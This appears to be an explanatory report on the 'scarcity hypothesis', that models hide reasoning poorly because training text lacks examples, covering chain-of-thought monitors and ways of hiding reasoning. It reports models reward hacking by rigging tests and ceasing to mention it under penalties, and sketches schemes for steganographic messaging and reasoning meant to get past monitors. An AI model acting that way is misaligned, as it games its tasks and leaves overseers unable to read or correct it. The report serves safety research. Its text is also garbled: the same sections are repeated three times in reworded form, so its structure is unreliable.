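# Does a Shortage of Examples in Training Text Limit How Well AI Models Hide Their Reasoning?

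## The scarcity hypothesis and the kinds of hidden reasoning it covers

The scarcity hypothesis is the claim that AI language models are bad at hiding their reasoning because the text they learned from contains almost no examples of hidden reasoning. It goes back to a remark by Roger and Greenblatt (2023) in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The reasoning in question is what many models write down before they answer. Developers read it to catch misbehaviour, but this check loses most of its value if a model can disguise what it writes. It therefore matters why models seem to be bad at this and how long that reason will hold.

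### From predicting text to thinking on paper

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in the pretraining corpus, a very large collection of mostly human-written text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked examples that developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training makes those attempts more or less likely according to a reward. Someone has to supply the examples for SFT, but RL can work without anyone knowing in advance what a good attempt looks like, as long as a program or a person can score the result. Much of the argument about scarcity depends on this difference.

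A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers first got chains of thought by prompting models to think step by step, which improved their performance on hard problems. With newer "reasoning models", developers use RL to search for chains of thought that end in a high-scoring answer (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

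Writing things down helps because a transformer, the usual model design, sends information only once through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Within that forward pass, nothing can travel back from a late layer to an early one, so the model has to write a late result out as a token and read it again to put it through another round of computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the chain of thought to working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They say current models have an "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on a hard enough task the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

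A model's architecture makes it need to write out its reasoning, but nothing in the architecture prevents it from giving its tokens private meanings. Readability is only a habit, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to a "natural language prior" from pretraining. A model that has learned from human prose tends to use words roughly as people do. Whether a model could disguise its reasoning therefore depends on how strong this habit is and whether the model has the skill to depart from it.

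### Why developers read chains of thought

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought or output for signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues used one while OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks. The model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not want. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also saw the chain of thought caught 95%. The chain of thought helps because models often write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack" from transcripts like these. OpenAI later ran a wider set of tests and again found that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought.

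Developers now typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). How well this works depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For a chain of thought, monitorability is how much a monitor can learn by reading it. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

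Reading a model's chain of thought can also provide evidence that it is not planning something. Suppose some kind of sabotage takes twenty steps of planning, more than a model can manage without writing them down. If no such planning appears in the chain of thought, the model is presumably not planning this kind of sabotage. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) points out that essentially the only way this argument can fail is if the planning is hidden in text that seems to be about something else.

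### Four ways of hiding reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is load-bearing when the model needs the written words to reach its answer. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from two other cases in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. A chain of thought is vacuous if it does not help the model at all. Reasoning is internalized if the model uses the extra forward passes that writing gives it but does not need the particular words it writes.

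Skaf and colleagues also test whether a model relies on its notes, using a puzzle about a coin. The puzzle states which side is up at the start and whether each flip landed on the same side as before, and the model has to name the final side. When they forced the model's notes to begin with a fixed entry for the first flip, regardless of the actual result, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, which shows that the model was relying on its notes.

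Researchers had often found that chains of thought misreport how a model reached its answer. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team, use the distinction to reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the chain of thought to reach its answer. They add that the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would need difficult reasoning.

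The coin puzzle also shows how reasoning can be hidden. Suppose someone has written the answer at the bottom of the page. The model copies it, but writes in its chain of thought that it followed the flips one by one and arrived at tails. This is omission, in which the model leaves out the revealing thought or replaces it with an innocent reason. The chain of thought contains no trace of the copying to decode. Omission works only when the model doesn't need to write out the missing reasoning to reach its answer.

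Encoded reasoning is still written out, but in a different form. In one successful run by Skaf and colleagues, training penalised the words "Heads" and "Tails", so the model wrote "R" and "L" instead and kept tracking the coin, with every step visible. A reader may not know what the letters stand for, but can tell that something is odd and would soon work out a code this simple.

In steganographic messaging, the model passes on information it already has and does no calculation in the text. Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas a cipher hides only its content. For example, the model might know that the coin landed on tails, and have agreed with a partner that a soup recipe beginning with onions means tails and one beginning with carrots means heads. When it writes the onion recipe, the partner learns the result, but other readers see only a soup recipe.

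If the model doesn't already know the answer, it has to work it out as it writes. Suppose it must follow a long run of coin flips, too many to track silently, while writing what appears to be a packing list for a holiday. Each line involves an arbitrary choice, such as a scarf or a hat, and the model uses that choice to record which side of the coin is up. To write the next line, it has to read the last one, apply the next flip and choose an item accordingly, while keeping the list sensible. The model needs the list to work out the answer, but a reader sees only a packing list. Carrying out a computation step by step inside text that appears to be about something else is called steganographic reasoning.

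All of these can count as obfuscation, a general term for changes to the chain of thought that keep a monitor from seeing the reasoning behind a behaviour while the behaviour continues. Skaf and colleagues note that whether the reasoning is hidden depends on the monitor. "R" and "L" get past a program that searches for forbidden words, but they fool few other readers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three kinds: the chain of thought may lack the needed information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. Omission is the first kind. Encoded and steganographic reasoning are both the second kind, but they differ greatly in practice because encoded reasoning at least gives a developer a reason to look harder.

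Papers on hidden reasoning use the same terms for different things. This report uses encoded reasoning, steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning as Schulz and colleagues do. Roger and Greenblatt use "encoded reasoning" to mean steps concealed in innocent-looking text, which this report calls steganographic reasoning. Skaf and colleagues use "steganographic" for what this report calls encoded reasoning, since they require only that a given monitor misses the reasoning and that the model relies on it to reach its answer. Someone who reads that RL has produced "steganographic" chains of thought, and who remembers Roger and Greenblatt's doubts about "encoded reasoning", could easily conclude that experiment has refuted those doubts, even though the two claims are about different abilities.

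### The hypothesis and the first reply to it

Roger and Greenblatt worried that training could give models an incentive to hide their reasoning. Developers often trained models both to write a chain of thought that human raters approved of and to reach the answer that counted as correct. These goals sometimes conflict, because the best way to reach the rewarded answer can involve steps that the raters would dislike. A model could then benefit from using those steps and concealing them, for instance by encoding them in its choice between two phrasings that a reader would find equally good. But Roger and Greenblatt also noted that such reasoning "very rarely appears in LLM pretraining data", and so might be very hard for a model to learn.

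That single sentence in an introduction is the full original statement, and Roger and Greenblatt did not test it. They cited an earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that rewording a model's chain of thought made little difference to its answers on mathematics and logic problems. If the model had been storing intermediate results in its exact choice of words, a paraphrase should have destroyed them. The finding is decent evidence that models of 2023 were not reasoning steganographically on those problems, but it is not evidence about the cause.

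The hypothesis seems to rest on the idea that a model learns a skill in pretraining when the skill helps it predict text. Textbooks, proofs and forum answers spell out their reasoning steps, so a model that can follow the steps predicts such text better. For a model to learn hidden reasoning in the same way, the corpus would need passages that hide a calculation in, say, a letter about gardening, and in which noticing the calculation helps to predict the next word. Such passages hardly exist, and any that do are of little use to a model that has not worked out the scheme, because it cannot tell them from ordinary text.

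The first reply, from the same paper, is that a model trained by RL learns from its own attempts, not only by imitation. It can therefore acquire behaviour that people never wrote down, as long as the behaviour earns reward. Roger and Greenblatt's example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which became better than the humans whose games it trained on. They wrote that models might likewise learn steganography if they can "explore their way into it". Skaf and colleagues also argue that although such behaviour is rare in existing datasets, RL rewards performance whether or not it imitates those datasets.

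Steganographic reasoning could greatly increase how much hidden thinking a model can do. Roger and Greenblatt observe that a model without a hidden scratchpad can perform only about as many consecutive steps of secret thought as it has layers before it must write something in the open. If the model can hide reasoning in what it writes, the limit becomes, in principle, the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 layers writing 1,000 tokens could then take 100,000 hidden steps instead of 100. No real scheme would come near this figure, since ordinary-looking text has little room for hidden information, but the potential gain explains why people worry about steganography even though models can already do some thinking silently.

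I would lean less on AlphaGo than the reply does.

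## The scarcity hypothesis and the kinds of hidden reasoning it covers

The scarcity hypothesis is the claim that AI language models are bad at hiding their reasoning because the text they learned from contains almost no examples of hidden reasoning. It comes from a remark in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The hypothesis concerns the reasoning that many models write down before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but the check loses most of its value if a model can disguise what it writes. It therefore matters why models seem to be bad at this and how long that reason will continue to apply.

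### From predicting text to thinking on paper

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human-written text, called the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked examples that developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes those attempts more or less likely according to a reward. Much of the argument about scarcity depends on the fact that someone has to supply the examples for SFT, while RL can work without anyone knowing in advance what a good attempt looks like, as long as a program or a person can score the result.

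A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers first got chains of thought by prompting models to think step by step, which improved their performance on hard problems. With newer "reasoning models", developers use RL to search for chains of thought that end in a high-scoring answer (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

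Writing things down helps a model because of how it processes information. A model of the usual design (a transformer) produces each token by sending information once through a fixed stack of layers. Within that forward pass, nothing can travel from a later layer back to an earlier one. To run a late result through the early layers, the model has to write it out as a token and read it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore compare the chain of thought to working memory. They say current models have the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on a hard enough task the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

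The architecture makes models need to write, but it doesn't prevent them from giving their tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of what models write to a "natural language prior" from pretraining, meaning that a model that has learned from human prose tends to use words roughly as people do. Whether a model could disguise its thinking therefore depends on how strong this tendency is and whether the model has the skill to depart from it.

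### Why developers read chains of thought

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought or output for signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues ran one while OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks. The model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not want. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also saw the chain of thought caught 95%. Seeing the chain of thought helps because models often write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack" from transcripts of this sort. OpenAI later ran a wider set of tests and again found that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought.

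Developers now typically have one frontier AI agent watch another by reviewing its actions and its reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). How well this works depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For a chain of thought, that means how much a monitor can learn by reading it. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some of them faster than the team had expected.

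Reading chains of thought also lets us draw conclusions from what is missing. If some kind of sabotage takes twenty steps of planning, more than a model can manage without writing, and no such planning appears in the chain of thought, the model is presumably not planning that sabotage. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that anyone who argues this way essentially has to rule out only the possibility that the planning is hidden in text that seems to be about something else.

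### Four ways of hiding reasoning

Written reasoning is load-bearing when the model needs the words to reach its answer. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from two other cases. A chain of thought is vacuous if it does not help the model at all. Reasoning is internalized if the model uses the extra forward passes that writing gives it but does not need the particular words it writes.

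Skaf and colleagues also test whether a model relies on its notes, using a puzzle about a coin. The puzzle states which side of the coin is up at the start and then, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model has to name the final side. When they forced the model's notes to begin with a fixed entry for the first flip, whether or not it was correct, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. That is close to chance, so the model was relying on its notes.

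Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, use the distinction to answer an old complaint that chains of thought often misreport how a model reached its answer. They reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model does not need its chain of thought to reach the answer, and that many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would need difficult reasoning.

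The coin puzzle also shows how a model can hide its reasoning. If someone has written the answer below the puzzle, the model might copy it but write in its chain of thought that it followed the flips one by one and arrived at tails. This is omission, in which the model leaves out the revealing thought or replaces it with an innocent reason. The text holds no trace of the copying, so there is nothing to decode. A model can omit reasoning only when it can reach its answer without writing that reasoning down.

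In encoded reasoning, the model still writes out every step but changes how it writes them. In one successful run by Skaf and colleagues, where training penalised the words "Heads" and "Tails", the model wrote "R" and "L" instead and kept tracking the coin. A reader may not know what the letters stand for, but can tell that something is odd and would soon work out a code this simple.

In steganographic messaging, a model passes on information it already has while hiding that there is a message at all, whereas a cipher hides only what the message says. For example, the model might know that the coin ended on tails and have agreed with a partner that a soup recipe beginning with onions means tails and one beginning with carrots means heads. If it writes the recipe that begins with onions, the partner learns the result and other readers see only a soup recipe. The model does no calculation in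 the text.

In another case, the model does not know the answer in advance. It must follow a long run of coin flips, too many to track silently, while writing what appears to be a packing list for a holiday. Each line involves an arbitrary choice, such as a scarf or a hat, which the model uses to record which side of the coin is up. To write the next line, it reads the last one, applies the next flip and chooses the matching item, while keeping the list plausible. The model needs the list to work out the answer. This is steganographic reasoning, in which a model carries out a computation step by step inside text that appears to be about something else.

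Obfuscation is the general word for changes to the chain of thought that keep a monitor from seeing the reasoning behind a behaviour that continues. Skaf and colleagues note that whether this works depends on the monitor. "R" and "L" get past a program that searches for forbidden words, but past few other readers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three kinds: the chain of thought may lack the needed information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to follow, or it may state everything clearly and the monitor may still get it wrong. Omission is a failure of the first kind. Encoded and steganographic reasoning are both of the second kind, but they differ greatly in practice, since only encoded reasoning gives a developer a reason to look harder.

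Papers on hidden reasoning define its terms differently. This report uses encoded reasoning, steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning as Schulz and colleagues do. Roger and Greenblatt use "encoded reasoning" for steps concealed in innocent-looking text, which this report calls steganographic reasoning. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning "steganographic" if a given monitor misses it and the model relies on it, which this report calls encoded reasoning. A reader who remembers Roger and Greenblatt's doubts about "encoded reasoning" and then reads that RL has produced "steganographic" chains of thought could easily conclude that experiments have refuted those doubts, when the two claims are about different abilities.

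### The hypothesis and the first reply to it

Roger and Greenblatt worried that two training incentives could conflict and lead models to hide their reasoning. Developers often trained models both to write a chain of thought that human raters approved of and to reach the answer that counted as correct. Sometimes the best way to reach the rewarded answer involves steps that the raters would not like. A model could then get more reward by keeping those steps and concealing them, for instance in its choice between two phrasings that a reader would find equally good. But Roger and Greenblatt also noted that this kind of reasoning "very rarely appears in LLM pretraining data", so it might be very hard for a model to learn.

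Roger and Greenblatt stated the hypothesis in a single sentence of their introduction and did not test it. They cited an earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that models working on mathematics and logic problems were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their chains of thought. If a model had been storing intermediate results in its choice of words, paraphrasing the chain of thought should have destroyed them. This is decent evidence that the models of 2023 were not reasoning steganographically on those problems, but it does not establish why.

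The hypothesis seems to rest on the idea that a model learns a skill in pretraining when the skill helps it predict text. Textbooks, proofs and forum answers show their working, so a model that can follow the working predicts them better. To learn hidden reasoning the same way, a model would need passages such as a letter about gardening that also encodes a calculation, where noticing the calculation helps predict the next word. Such passages hardly exist. Any that do would teach the model little, because a model that hasn't worked out the encoding scheme can't tell them from ordinary letters.

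Roger and Greenblatt give the first reply in the same paper. A model that trains by RL learns from its own attempts, so it can acquire behaviour that people never wrote down if that behaviour earns reward. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which became better than the humans whose games it trained on. They wrote that models might likewise learn steganography if they can "explore their way into it". Skaf and colleagues also argue that although such behaviour is rare in existing datasets, RL rewards performance whether or not it resembles anything a person has written.

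Steganographic reasoning could greatly increase how many consecutive steps of secret thought a model can perform. Roger and Greenblatt observe that a model without a hidden scratchpad can perform only about as many such steps as it has layers before it must write something in the open. If the model can hide reasoning in what it writes, the limit becomes, in principle, the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. For an imaginary model with 100 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 100,000 steps instead of 100. A real scheme would probably fall far short of this, since ordinary-looking text has limited room for hidden information, but the potential gain is why people worry about disguised reasoning even though a model can already do some thinking silently.

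The comparison with AlphaGo only partly supports the reply. Each small improvement in a Go player helps it win slightly more games, but half a hidden scratchpad may bring no benefit. A model that records the coin in its packing list but never reads the record back has gained no accuracy and has made the list a little worse. Roger and Greenblatt's reply therefore depends heavily on the condition that follows its "if".

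Baker and colleagues give another reason to expect RL to favour plain language. They argue that because models start from human text, the chains of thought that help most in reaching a correct answer are likely to be in human language and about the task. For example, a programming agent might be able to either fix the code or rig the tests. Once it has written that the problem looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to rig the tests than fix the code (P(rig | chain of thought) > P(fix | chain of thought)). Because the plain statement of intent makes rigging more likely, RL strengthens the statement along with the act if rigging earns reward. A disguised statement would not make rigging more likely in a model that had never seen such a statement acted upon.

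Training text may therefore affect hidden reasoning in two ways. The scarcity hypothesis is that models are unskilled at concealing their reasoning because the text contains few examples of hidden reasoning. Separately, models may reason plainly by default because the text contains so much plain reasoning. A model could have the skill to hide its reasoning and seldom use it, so the observation that models usually think in readable English is only weak support for the scarcity hypothesis. The default also might not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that much larger amounts of RL on outcomes alone might pull chains of thought away from legible language, and they cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted in this way.

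### An uneven shortage

Human writing contains many examples of concealment. People give false reasons in resignation letters, companies describe dismissals as restructuring in press releases, and characters in novels say one thing while wanting another, often with a narrator who explains the difference. A model trained on this text has seen omission in many kinds of writing, often alongside the real motive. If a model's skill at hiding its reasoning comes from examples, it should be able to omit its real reasons easily.

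Encoded reasoning also has some precedent in private shorthand and in algebra, where arbitrary letters carry a calculation from line to line. Steganographic messaging appears in acrostics, spy stories, and puzzle books that print the solution at the back. But people almost never work through a problem inside a cover text, because they can do the work in their head or on private paper and write the innocent letter afterwards. A language model working on a hard problem has to reason in the same text that the monitor reads.

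The scarcity hypothesis is mainly about steganographic reasoning. It gives little reason to expect models to struggle with omission, so a model learning to stop mentioning its motives does not count against it. Ranking these kinds of hidden reasoning by scarcity is a judgement about what people write, and experiments have to show whether models' ability follows the same order.

### What should be true if scarcity is the limit

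If the scarcity hypothesis is right, models should handle codes that are common in their training text much better than equally simple codes that are rare. If a model does about as well with a scheme nobody has ever used, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis's central claim.

A concealment demonstration is a training text that shows reasoning carried out while hidden from a reader. If models lack only such examples, SFT on a modest number of them should teach the skill quickly, and the skill should then carry over to new tasks. Roger and Greenblatt showed that this kind of teaching is possible by teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo one simple scheme from examples. It is harder to say how much teaching a full hidden computation takes. If models need far more examples for it than for other unfamiliar skills, something besides scarcity is limiting them.

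Under the scarcity hypothesis, reinforcement learning should stall because the model has no first success to reinforce. Schulz and colleagues write that RL has to discover a behaviour before it can reinforce it. If a single attempt has probability p of containing a working hidden computation, the model will need about 1/p attempts to produce one. The computation has at least two parts, writing the running result into the cover text and reading it back. If each occurred by chance once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other, both would occur together once in a million. These numbers are invented, but the probabilities do multiply, and every further part that has to be in place before any reward arrives makes a first success less likely. A hint, a reward for partial progress or a handful of demonstrations should remove the obstacle. If a model found its own scheme in a short training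 run without such help, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Finally, if models hide their reasoning poorly because the corpus lacks examples of hidden reasoning, developers could make them better at it by adding such examples, or keep them worse by filtering them out. Roger and Greenblatt mention in passing that the most sensitive research on steganography could be kept out of training data. The effect would depend on the kind of text. An article stating that monitors read chains of thought contains no hidden reasoning, so it might give a model a reason to hide something without making it any better at hiding.

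### Rival explanations

Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and they list possible explanations. One is that current training gives models little reason to hide anything. The usual RL for reasoning models rewards the final answer and doesn't grade the chain of thought, so a model gains nothing by disguising it. If so, the absence of hidden reasoning doesn't show that models are incapable of it, and they could start soon after developers begin to penalise what they write. When Baker and colleagues did this, their model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which is omission rather than steganography. Developers may also put pressure on the chain of thought by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's final answers to look good may affect its chain of thought, because many of the same weights produce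 both.

Another explanation is that models have weak control over their reasoning. CoT controllability is how often a model obeys instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought, such as an instruction to write only in lower case. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models. A model that cannot keep to lower case while it thinks is unlikely to be able to hide its reasoning in other text, such as a packing list. OpenAI states that it does not yet understand why the scores are so low. Scarcity could be part of the reason, since people seldom write out their private thoughts to someone else's specification, so the two explanations may overlap.

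I think the most serious alternative to the scarcity hypothesis is that the task is too hard to do in one pass through the network.

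## The scarcity hypothesis and the kinds of hidden reasoning it covers

The scarcity hypothesis is the claim that AI language models are bad at hiding their reasoning because the text they learned from contains almost no examples of hidden reasoning. It goes back to a remark by Roger and Greenblatt (2023) in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Reasoning here means the working-out that many models write down before they answer, which developers read to catch misbehaviour. This check loses most of its value if a model can disguise its reasoning, so it matters why models seem to be bad at this and how long that reason will hold.

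### From predicting text to thinking on paper

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, called the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its internal weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked examples that developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes those attempts more or less likely according to a reward. Much of the argument about scarcity depends on the fact that SFT needs someone to supply examples, while RL needs only a program or person that can score the result, even if nobody knows in advance what a good attempt looks like.

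A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers first got chains of thought by prompting models to think step by step, which improved their performance on hard problems. With newer "reasoning models", developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to search for chains of thought that end in a high-scoring answer (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

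Writing things down helps a model because of how it is built. A transformer, the usual design, produces each token in a single forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, and during that pass later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones. To use a late result in further computation, the model has to write it out as a token and read it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore compare the chain of thought to working memory. They say current models have what they call the externalized reasoning property: on a hard enough task, the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

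The architecture creates the need to write, but it doesn't prevent a model from giving its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to a "natural language prior" from pretraining, meaning that a model that has learned from human prose tends to use words roughly as people do. Whether a model could disguise its reasoning therefore depends on how firm this learned habit is and whether the model has the skill to depart from it.

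### Why developers read chains of thought

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought or output for signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues ran one while OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks. The model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not want. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, and one that also saw the chain of thought caught 95%. The chain of thought helps because models often write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack" from transcripts of this sort. OpenAI later ran a wider set of tests and again found that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought.

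The practice has since become common. Developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). How well this works depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitorability of a chain of thought is how much a monitor can learn by reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

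Chains of thought can also provide evidence that a model is not planning something. Suppose some kind of sabotage takes twenty steps of planning, more than a model can manage without writing. If no such planning appears in the chain of thought, the model is presumably not planning that sabotage. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that essentially the only other possibility to rule out is that the planning is hidden in text that seems to be about something else.

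### Four ways of hiding reasoning

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, distinguish three kinds of chain of thought. A chain of thought is load-bearing if the model needs the written words to reach its answer. It is vacuous if it does not help the model at all. It is internalized if the model uses the extra forward passes that writing gives it but does not need the particular words it writes.

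Skaf and colleagues also give a way to tell whether a model relies on its notes, using a puzzle about a coin. The puzzle states which side of the coin is up at the start and then, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model has to name the final side. When they forced the model's notes to begin with a fixed entry for the first flip, whether or not it was correct, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, so the model was relying on its notes.

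Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, apply the distinction to an old complaint that chains of thought often misreport how a model reached its answer. They reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model can answer without the chain of thought, and that many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would need difficult reasoning.

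The coin puzzle also shows how reasoning can be hidden. If someone has written the answer below the puzzle, the model might copy it, then claim in its chain of thought that it followed the flips one by one and arrived at tails. This is omission, in which the model leaves out the revealing thought or replaces it with an innocent reason. The text contains no trace of the copying, so there is nothing to decode. The model can omit a thought only if it doesn't need to write it down to reach the answer.

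In encoded reasoning, the model still writes out its reasoning but changes its form. In one successful run by Skaf and colleagues, training penalised the words "Heads" and "Tails", and the model wrote out every step of tracking the coin with "R" and "L" in their place. A reader may not know what the letters stand for, but can tell that something is odd and would soon work out a code this simple.

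In steganographic messaging, the model conveys information it already has. Steganography hides the existence of a message, while a cipher hides only its contents. Suppose the model knows that the coin ended on tails, and has agreed with a partner that a soup recipe beginning with onions means tails and one beginning with carrots means heads. It writes the onion recipe, which tells the partner the result but looks like an ordinary recipe to everyone else. The model does no calculation in the text.

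In another case, the model doesn't know the answer in advance. It must follow a series of coin flips too long to track silently while writing what appears to be a packing list for a holiday. Each line involves an arbitrary choice, such as a scarf or a hat, and the model uses that choice to record which side of the coin is up. To write the next line, it has to read the last one, apply the next flip and choose the matching item, and the list must still make sense as a list. The model needs the list to work out the answer, but a reader sees only a packing list. This is steganographic reasoning, in which a model carries out a computation step by step inside text that appears to be about something else.

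Obfuscation means changes to the chain of thought that keep a monitor from seeing the reasoning behind a behaviour that continues. As Skaf and colleagues note, whether a monitor sees that reasoning depends on the monitor. For example, "R" and "L" get past a program that searches for forbidden words, but past few other readers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three kinds. The chain of thought may lack the needed information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to follow, or it may state everything clearly and the monitor may still get it wrong. Omission belongs to the first kind, and encoded and steganographic reasoning both belong to the second. These two differ greatly in practice, because encoded reasoning at least gives a developer a reason to look harder.

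Papers differ in how they use these terms. This report uses encoded reasoning, steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning as Schulz and colleagues do. What Roger and Greenblatt call "encoded reasoning" is steganographic reasoning here, because they mean steps concealed in innocent-looking text. What Skaf and colleagues call "steganographic" is encoded reasoning here, because they require only that a given monitor misses the reasoning and that the model relies on it. Someone who reads that RL has produced "steganographic" chains of thought, and who remembers Roger and Greenblatt's doubts about "encoded reasoning", could easily conclude that experiment has refuted those doubts, even though the two claims are about different abilities.

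### The hypothesis and the first reply to it

Roger and Greenblatt worried that training could give models an incentive to hide their reasoning. Developers often trained models both to write a chain of thought that human raters approved of and to reach the answer that counted as correct. Sometimes the best way to reach that answer involves steps the raters would dislike. A model could then get more reward by using those steps but hiding them, for instance in its choice between two phrasings that a reader would find equally good. But Roger and Greenblatt also wrote that this kind of reasoning "very rarely appears in LLM pretraining data", and so might be very hard for a model to learn.

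The original statement is a single sentence in an introduction, and Roger and Greenblatt did not test it. They did cite an earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that models working on mathematics and logic problems were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their chains of thought. If a model had been storing intermediate results in its choice of words, paraphrasing should have destroyed them. The finding is decent evidence that the models of 2023 were not reasoning steganographically on those problems, but it does not show why.

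The hypothesis seems to start from the idea that a model picks up a skill in pretraining when the skill helps it predict text. Textbooks, proofs and forum answers show their working, so a model that can follow the working predicts them better. For hidden working to have the same effect, the corpus would need passages in which a calculation is hidden inside, say, a letter about gardening, and in which noticing the calculation helps to predict the next word. Such passages are very rare. Any that do exist would teach a model little unless it had already worked out how the calculation was hidden, because it couldn't otherwise tell them from ordinary letters.

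Roger and Greenblatt give the first reply in the same paper. A model that trains by RL learns from its own attempts, so it can acquire behaviour that people never wrote down if that behaviour earns reward. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which became better than the humans in its training data. They wrote that models might likewise learn steganography if they can "explore their way into it". Skaf and colleagues also argue that such behaviour is rare in existing datasets, but that RL rewards performance whether or not it resembles anything a person has written.

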